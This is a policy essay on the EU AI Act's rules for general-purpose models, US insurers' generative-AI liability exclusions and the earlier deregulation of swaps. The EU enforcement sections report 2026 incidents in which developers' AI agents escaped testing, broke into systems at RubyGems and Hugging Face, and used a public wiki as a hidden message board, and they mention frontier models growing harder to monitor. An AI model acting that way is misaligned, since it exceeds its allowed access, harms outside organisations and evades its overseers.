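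A company that gave such a system a specific purpose and put it on the market would become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. In a progress report that month, the presidency explained that the original developer might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied (Council of the EU, 2021). That is true, but the small firm with the CV tool has just as little influence over how the developer trained the LLM. According to the report, several member states wanted to reconsider how the Act divided responsibility along the supply chain.

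Slovenia's draft also excluded AI systems used only for research and development. Governments soon dropped the exclusion of general-purpose AI but kept the research exclusion, which became the main subject of legal dispute when the Commission began to enforce the Act in 2026.

### The reversal in 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and deleted Article 52a in May. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French draft covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the high-risk duties, with the stated aim of sharing responsibility fairly among the companies involved. An LLM developer would have had duties because somebody might use the model to rank applicants, even if the developer never offered it for that.

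The Czech presidency softened this in the second half of the year. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the high-risk rules would no longer apply directly. The Commission would decide later how to adapt them in an implementing act, a detailed regulation adopted under an existing law. A developer could also avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. This would have given the developer's description of its product much of the importance it has in US medical device law.

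EU governments changed their position before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their ambassadors had unanimously approved the Czech text on 18 November (Council of the EU, 2022), and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The early debate was therefore mostly about which companies should bear the costs of compliance, not about the dangers of chatbots.

Companies lobbied against the change. BusinessEurope, a federation of national employers' groups, objected that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", in which duties depend on how risky a use is. OpenAI told EU officials in a September 2022 paper, which TIME later published, that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, instead wanted the Act to be ready for rapid progress. Its paper *General Purpose AI and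 the AI Act* (2022) proposed changes to the French articles.

### Parliament's rules and the push for self-regulation

By the time Parliament voted in June 2023, millions of people were using ChatGPT. Parliament proposed duties for developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data for bias, involve independent experts in testing and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

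In November 2023, when negotiations between Parliament and the Council were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that developers would have published data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. There would have been no penalties at first, according to Euractiv (2023).

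In the paper, as quoted by TechInformed, the three governments mainly argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", not in the technology. They also opposed "un-tested norms". Commercial interests mattered too. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were Europe's best-known developers of foundation models, and both had pressed for lighter rules. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government with concerns about the plan.

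The argument for regulating applications rather than models is reasonable for many harms. An LLM that writes slightly biased summaries does little damage in a poetry app and a lot in a hiring tool. But some faults affect every product built on a model, and only the developer can correct them at the source. The incidents of summer 2026 are stronger evidence against the three governments' view, because the agents that broke into other organisations' systems were still being tested by their developers and weren't part of any customer's product.

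Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had proposed a compromise that the three countries did not support, and ambassadors were still discussing it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. A week later, negotiators reached a deal that imposed some binding duties on providers of all general-purpose models and more on providers of the most powerful ones. The three governments got a code of practice as a way to comply, lighter duties for many open-source models and a high threshold for the strictest rules, but the deal still included fines.

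### The rules for general-purpose models

The final Act deals with AI that has no specific intended purpose by separating models from systems. A model is the trained software component, while a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a CV-screening tool. The duties attached to a system still depend largely on its intended purpose, but a model's provider has duties whatever people use the model for.

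#### Duties of every provider

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test for which models count as general-purpose. The developer must have used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train the model, and it must be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request
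- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation duties do not apply to free, open-source models whose parameters and architecture are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. Negotiators had already included much of this exemption, and the systemic-risk limit on it, in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) during the last days of the talks.

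#### The threshold for systemic risk

Systemic risk means large-scale harm that could come from the most capable models and spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's numerical settings) by the number of pieces of text in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. The same model trained on 20 trillion pieces would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

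The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. This flexibility is necessary because training computation is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, so a model just below the threshold today may be stronger than one that exceeded it in 2023.

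#### Additional duties

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must protect the models and the computers they run on against attack. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

#### The code of practice

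The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

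The code is much more specific than the Act. For example, it lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that providers must always assess, and it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It serves much the same purpose as the model-risk guidance that no longer covers US banks' use of generative AI, but it supports duties that the Commission can enforce.

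#### Enforcement powers

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties or giving misleading answers. Before ordering changes, it will usually start a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

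### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Cornelißen says the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

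The office also opened a channel for complaints from companies that build on other companies' models, and another for whistleblowers. These channels may be important because only about 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety earlier in the year, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

#### Incident reports

The summer's incidents tested the duty to report. In September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about the attack, though the company was in contact with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.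 OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received that report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. This is some evidence against relying on self-regulation, since the office could make a legal demand when voluntary cooperation fell short.

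In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

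#### Whether the Act covers testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish companies for these incidents, because they happened during tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption developed from the research exclusion in Slovenia's draft.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act covers some of what happens before release, because providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, and that word would otherwise seem to mean little. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case would be easier to make if the model was already on sale in the EU at the time.

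The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An agent that escapes from a closed test does not fit that definition well, even if it reaches real computers, as Hugging Face's were. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission will have little power over the stage at which developers know least about what their models will do.

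### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, kept the original start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. It mainly postponed the older part of the Act. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the CV tool, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, moved to 2 August 2028.

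The amendments also set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for generative systems already on the market to label their output in a machine-detectable form, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Governments had discussed a six-month grace period but settled on four months. The amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

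Negotiators also had to decide who supervises a product when one company makes both the product and the model inside it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) listed how to divide this work between the AI Office and national authorities among the points still open. A single supervisor could examine the model and the product together, while two supervisors might each assume that the other was dealing with a fault.

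The postponement has reversed the Act's original priorities. The Commission designed the law for systems with risky purposes, and an early draft left out general-purpose AI. At the end of 2026, the developer of an LLM has enforceable duties, but a company that uses the model to rank job applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The company must still obey discrimination and data protection laws.

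### What the separate rules achieved

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission's proposal does not mention general-purpose AI |
| November 2021 | Slovenia's draft excludes it |
| May 2022 | France's draft covers it |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on separate rules for models |
| August 2024 | The Act comes into force |
| August 2025 | Providers' duties begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |

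More than five years passed between the proposal and enforceable rules, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The exclusion caused little of this delay, since it lasted six months and appeared only in a draft. Much of the time was spent arguing about what should replace it and giving companies time to prepare. The OCC's non-binding framework for bank examiners took only seven months.

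The clearest gain is that a public authority can now question AI developers directly and test their models. The AI Office can ask a developer for its training documents and fine it for a false answer, whereas US bank examiners mostly have to go through the banks to get information from developers.

There is less evidence that the rules have made models safer. The RubyGems attack and the Hugging Face break-in both happened after the duties took effect, though before the Commission could fine anyone. The office also relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several nonprofits, researchers and members of Parliament pointed out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training computation and test results.

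### Between the model and the product

The firm with the CV tool is better off under the final Act than it would have been under Slovenia's draft, because the LLM's developer must now tell it what the model can and cannot do. But the firm is still responsible for the finished tool. If it finds that the tool gives low ranks to people who took time off to raise children, it can change its instructions to the LLM and test again, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer only has to publish a summary of the training data, which is unlikely to reveal the cause.

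The Act tries to deal with this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. A firm with ten employees will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, as a small bank would. If the developer's documents are inadequate, the firm can complain to the AI Office. Its grounds are weaker if the documents are adequate but the developer replaces the model, because the Act requires developers to keep documentation up to date but not to keep old versions of the model available.

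A company that adapts a model can become a model provider, but this will be rare. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, far more than a firm normally uses to adapt an LLM to CVs. Such firms will therefore mostly answer to national authorities, many of which are not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

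The most awkward case is an employer that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants. Suppose it pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. If this counts as changing the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and will have to document and test it from December 2027, which few employers could do. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help by providing information and technical access, but the Act exempts it if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

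## Insurers' exclusions of generative AI from liability policies

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. People can sue a company over harm from its AI even where no regulator has written rules for it, and most companies buy liability insurance to pay for lawsuits. Some writers on public policy expect insurers to discipline new technology where regulators hold back, because an insurer that might have to pay has a reason to check how its customers use AI. An insurer has less reason to check if its policies exclude those claims.

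### How insurers can discipline a technology

Suppose a power-tool maker uses an LLM to answer customers' questions. Its insurer could lower the premium if the maker tests the LLM after every update. The insurer could also require a person to approve any advice about removing a safety guard, and send an auditor each year to check the records.

Insurers have influenced safety this way before. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments still adopt its model codes. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash-test ratings have shaped vehicle design for decades.

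Insurers' discipline extends only to harm that leads to a claim. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call insurance a complement to clear liability law, not a replacement. Few businesses would sue a bank for refusing them a loan because of an LLM's mistake, so the bank's insurer has little reason to ask how the bank tests its LLM.

An insurer needs to know roughly how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on how much an insurer can find out about its customers' AI. An insurer that cannot see how customers use AI may attract the most careless ones, and others may take less care once they have cover.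 The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data".

CSIS illustrates the difficulty of pricing AI risk with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It describes them as the same failure, a system confidently generating false content, but according to S&P Global, the settlement was over pirated books that Anthropic used for training. An airline that buys access to a chatbot does not face that risk, so the range makes ordinary users look harder to insure than they are.

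### The standard exclusions

A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for these policies. About 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, according to an estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

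ISO's exclusions for generative AI are optional. An insurer can attach one to every policy, to a few risky customers' policies or to none.

| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer follows a chatbot's advice and loses a finger |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An LLM writes an advertisement that defames a competitor |
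| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work | A deck collapses a year after a builder used an LLM to calculate its load |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses". The word "responses" could extend the exclusion well beyond chatbots. For example, an insurer might argue that a credit score is a response, although a conventional credit model is not generative in the usual sense.

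A small use of AI may be enough to lose cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. A contractor who used an LLM only to write a thank-you letter should still have cover if a deck they built collapses, since the letter did not contribute to the collapse.

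### Broader exclusions from individual insurers

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Berkley introduced it for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. These policies often pay for purely financial harm, such as losses from bad advice, which general liability policies mostly do not cover. Berkley's exclusion could therefore affect an adviser whose LLM misreads a client's accounts, while the ISO forms probably would not.

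Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could cause a company to lose its cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint. The risk is real because insurers often decide from the complaint whether to pay for a company's defence. But plaintiffs usually want the defendant to have insurance that can pay their claim, so many would have a reason not to mention AI.

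AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims would probably increase, but has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, CSIS reports. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed it was working on further exclusions for agentic AI.

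### What state regulators approved

US insurers generally have to file new policy forms with each state where they want to use them, and some states must approve a form first. According to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, "file-and-use" laws let an insurer treat a form as approved if the state does not reject it within a set time. Regulators that rejected AI exclusions objected to overly broad language, poor definitions of generative AI, conflicts with new state AI laws and clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend its customer.

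Regulators rarely rejected generative AI exclusions. Big “I”, a trade group for insurance agents, reports an analysis of filings from January to late April 2026. Regulators had approved over 41% of the generative AI exclusions in those filings and disapproved less than 1%. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers. The two figures may cover different filings, and many of those in the first analysis were probably still pending. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, but they may also have received the most.

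When a regulator approves an exclusion, insurers may use it but do not have to. CSIS therefore overstates the case when it says state commissioners and form drafters "have decided to contract capacity". Regulators could preserve some cover by rejecting broad wording, but they cannot easily make an insurer sell a policy it considers unprofitable. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions insurers might "just walk away from the risk".

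#### How many insurers use the exclusions

More than 60 property and casualty insurance groups had filed AI exclusions by the time of the CSIS study. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filing records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

These numbers do not show how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer that files one form in 40 states could create 40 records without attaching the form to a policy. The later article *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same count of filings, despite its title.

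Lam said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but told Insurance Journal that competition might hold some insurers back, because customers may prefer a policy without the exclusion. Dozens of insurers can probably now exclude generative AI in most of the country, but it is unknown how many businesses have lost cover.

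### One faulty model and thousands of claims

Insurers' strongest reason for excluding AI is that many customers may depend on the same model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once.

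Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. It should expect 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the number will be between about 80 and 120 in most years. A premium of $1,300 per customer brings in $13 million, which covers the claims in more than 99 years out of 100, before the insurer's other costs.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same LLM, and there is a 1% chance per year that a fault in it causes every customer to claim. Each customer is no riskier than before, and the average yearly cost is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would need 77 years of premiums to collect that much.

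Independent claims are easier to predict when an insurer has more customers, because high and low losses average out. But if a fault in an LLM that all the customers used caused a $1 billion loss, four times as many customers would raise the loss to $4 billion. The insurer could limit the damage by choosing customers that use different LLMs, but it would have to know which model each one uses, including models inside software from other vendors.

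Real AI losses will fall between these two extremes. A shared fault might affect only customers who use the LLM for a certain task, and many of them might catch the mistake. No one yet has enough data to say how much of the losses would come from shared faults.

#### Whether correlation justifies the exclusions

The risk of many simultaneous claims is a good reason to limit cover for widespread failures, but a weaker one to exclude a single builder's mistake. According to Tom's Hardware, Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents while excluding events that could affect many customers at once. This exclusion fits the risk more closely than CG 40 47 does, but a builder may not be able to tell whether it applies, because they may not know if the LLM gave the same wrong answer to anyone else.

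Chubb's advice to customers also complicates the case for treating AI as a separate risk. Its *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* says that AI "significantly reshapes existing insured perils", such as cyberattacks and professional mistakes. The OCC takes a similar view of AI in banks. If AI mostly adds to familiar risks, an insurer could adjust its prices and conditions for those risks, provided it can learn enough about how customers use AI.

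### The growth in lawsuits

Insurers and commentators often cite a sharp rise in litigation. The main source is Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance. According to the passage quoted by The Royal Gazette, US litigation related to generative AI "grew 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025".

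The number of lawsuits grew from a small base. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) gives the report's total as just over 700 lawsuits between 2020 and 2025, with yearly growth of 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. If these percentages refer to new lawsuits each year, there were roughly 30 in 2021 and 350 in 2025. If they refer to the running total, that total was only about 65 in 2021.

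The acceleration is more informative than the 978% figure because it occurred when the numbers were already larger. But the lawsuits are weak evidence for excluding physical injuries. Patent claims made up 11.9% of cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% were "personal injury" claims about privacy and misuse of data. According to CSIS, only specialist policies cover patent infringement, so general liability insurers would not have paid the patent claims. Testudo, which compiled the data, also benefits if companies worry about being sued.

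### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are excluding. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The conditions vary widely:

- Munich Re's aiSure pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. For example, a lender and Munich Re might agree that a tool should read at least 98% of documents correctly, and the policy would pay if it managed only 95%.
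- Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million for hallucinations, poor performance and breaches of regulations. It requires continuing assessments of the model, according to Risk & Insurance.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Customers must meet its AIUC-1 standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators check them every quarter.
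- Testudo covers lawsuits against companies that use vendors' generative AI. Its policy does not involve invasive audits, and Testudo planned at first to turn away companies that develop or customise AI models, according to Big “I”.

AIUC's quarterly checks are the clearest case of insurance doing what a regulator might do. They are more frequent than the yearly reviews in the 2011 bank guidance, and a company that fails them can lose its cover. The reinsurance industry wants more testing of this kind. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re calls for tests with realistic and hostile inputs, repeated as developers update their models, which is much the same evidence that bank validators would want.

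Testudo's approach will probably appeal to companies that find audits expensive, and competition could push other insurers towards it. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. CSIS wants states to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and discloses that Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, sponsored its research.

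#### Who can buy these policies

Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product had replaced the cover that contractors were losing. Admitted products are sold by state-licensed insurers under the state's normal rules. Contractors may still find cover from specialist insurers outside the admitted market, but states generally review those policies less closely.

Large AI developers, by contrast, need more cover than insurers will sell them. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount in one settlement.

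Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what a customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $20,000 a year for an LLM and then loses a $2 million lawsuit over an injury could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI and some other vendors do protect customers against intellectual property claims.

### Where insurance fills the gap and where it widens it

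Insurance policies with serious testing requirements fill part of the gap that regulators left. An outside evaluator repeatedly checks the insured company's AI, and the company faces consequences if the AI fails a check. But few insurers appear to set such requirements, and the companies most likely to accept them are those that already control their AI well.

Where insurers attach them, the exclusions widen the gap in protection for small businesses that use a vendor's LLM. A builder who once had cover for a collapsed deck might have to pay the whole claim, and if the builder goes bankrupt, the injured person may get nothing. According to CSIS, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some AI claims and a specialist market would develop.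 That may happen, but a builder whose policy renews this year needs cover before then.

The exclusions reduce compensation for AI-related losses more than they reduce the pressure on businesses to use AI carefully. Older policies often covered AI only because they did not mention it, and insurers who had never asked about a customer's LLM were not supervising its use. A business that loses this "silent" cover may become more careful, since it now bears the losses itself.

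Private insurance does little to cover the largest failures that affect many businesses at once. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report by AIUC and co-authors from insurers, AI developers and research groups outlined a scheme modeled on US nuclear insurance. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe, an industry fund would pay up to some tens of billions, and the federal government would backstop both. Congress has not created such a scheme, so a fault in one widely used LLM could still leave thousands of businesses with claims that neither their insurers nor the developer would pay.

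## Earlier exclusions whose results are known

The exclusions of generative AI are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects, but two older American cases are easier to judge. In 2000, Congress excluded most swaps, a type of financial contract, from regulation. It reversed that decision ten years later, after a financial crisis. The FDA left much medical software alone under a draft policy that it published in 1987, never finalized, and withdrew in 2005.

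### How Congress excluded swaps

In a swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on an interest rate, a price or an event. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a variable rate and wants a predictable cost. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5% a year on that amount, and the bank pays it the variable rate in return. If the variable rate is 6%, the bank owes the company the difference, $1 million for the year. The company and the bank never exchange the $100 million, which is called the notional amount, so a market's total notional amount is usually far larger than the sum at risk.

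A credit default swap is similar to insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a particular borrower or bond defaults. Swaps are a type of derivative. Derivatives that the parties negotiate privately rather than on an exchange are called "over-the-counter" derivatives.

#### The 1993 exemptions

US law generally required futures contracts to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A court might have treated a swap as an illegal off-exchange future, which would have let the losing party refuse to pay. Congress therefore gave the CFTC power to grant exemptions. In 1993 the CFTC exempted non-standardised swaps negotiated between two parties, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*. The CFTC also exempted certain energy contracts that year.

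But swaps soon became more alike. The International Swaps Dealers Association (ISDA), the dealers' trade body, published a master agreement that settled terms such as what happens if one party defaults. Two banks could sign it once and then had to agree only on the price, amount and dates of each swap. This saved time and prevented disputes, but the standardisation also weakened the reason for the exemption. According to Public Citizen, Michael Greenberger, a law professor and former CFTC official, later testified that the contracts had become standardised enough to trade electronically, much like futures.

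#### The dispute of 1998

In May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, published a "concept release", a document agencies use to ask questions before proposing any rule. In it she asked whether the exemptions still suited the market. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected publicly the same day. They feared the questions alone would cast doubt on whether existing swaps were legal. ISDA opposed the release too, and in October Congress barred the CFTC from making new swap rules for about six months.

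By then a hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, had nearly collapsed. It held derivatives with a notional amount of more than $1 trillion and had less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks and securities firms to rescue it with $3.6 billion of their own money. The episode seemed to support Born, who left the CFTC in 1999. That November, as Greenberger (2010) recounts, a working group of the top financial regulators recommended deregulating swaps, and the CFTC's new chairman signed the recommendation.

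Lobbying only partly explains the exclusion. Lockwood argues in *From bombs to boons* that it became possible because officials' understanding of derivatives, and of risk itself, changed during the 1990s. Once officials saw swaps mainly as a way for sophisticated companies to manage risk, they came to see supervision as an obstacle to safety.

#### The 2000 Act and the size of the market

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which ISDA had supported, became law in December 2000. It excluded most over-the-counter derivatives between large or sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority and left the SEC little more than the power to pursue fraud in some of them. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made these contracts unenforceable.

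The first figure below comes from ISDA's surveys and covers only interest-rate and currency swaps and related options. The others come from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, and cover the whole over-the-counter market worldwide.

| Date | Stage | Notional amount |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | First year of the exemptions | $8.5 trillion |
| June 1998 | Dispute over the concept release | $72 trillion |
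| End of 2000 | Congress excludes swaps | $95 trillion |
| June 2008 | Peak before the crisis | $673 trillion |
| End of 2010 | Congress has reversed the exclusion | $601 trillion |

The market grew about sevenfold between the Act and the peak, or roughly 30% a year. Critics of the Act often cite this growth, but it is poor evidence of the Act's effect. ISDA's narrower count had grown even faster, by about 36% a year, between 1993 and 1997, when swaps were exempt but the CFTC could still regulate them. The Act's clearer effect was to prevent regulators from reversing the exemption as the market grew.

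### What the swaps exclusion contributed to the 2008 crisis

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, called the 2000 law "a key turning point". Six of its ten members supported that conclusion. They found that derivatives had contributed to the crisis in three ways. Credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy securities backed by risky mortgages, because the swaps promised to cover the losses. Other derivatives let investors place several bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. And when house prices fell, neither regulators nor banks could see who owed what to whom. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still trying to learn what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created.

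The clearest example is the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold about $79 billion of protection on mortgage-related securities. No regulator had required it to set money aside for these contracts. A required reserve of even 5% would have been about $4 billion, which might have discouraged AIG from selling so much. The US government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue the company.

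The inquiry found that deregulation barred state insurance regulators from overseeing AIG's swaps, and that they might otherwise have required reserves (Insurance Journal, 2011). It is uncertain whether they would have acted, because New York's insurance department had decided in June 2000, before the Act, that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss.

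Private contracts imposed some discipline. AIG's swaps used ISDA's framework, and many let the buyer demand collateral if the insured securities lost value or AIG's credit rating fell. These terms protected each buyer, but in September 2008 many buyers demanded collateral at about the same time, and AIG ran out of cash. A reserve rule would have made AIG set money aside before the losses began, while it could still afford to.

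#### The dissenters and other sceptics

Three of the four dissenting commissioners, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought it too simple to blame a lack of regulation. They pointed out that banks had also failed in European countries with different rules. They gave more weight to a worldwide credit bubble and to firms that had concentrated their risks in housing. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. He regarded AIG as an outlier and saw no good evidence that credit default swaps had spread the crisis between other firms.

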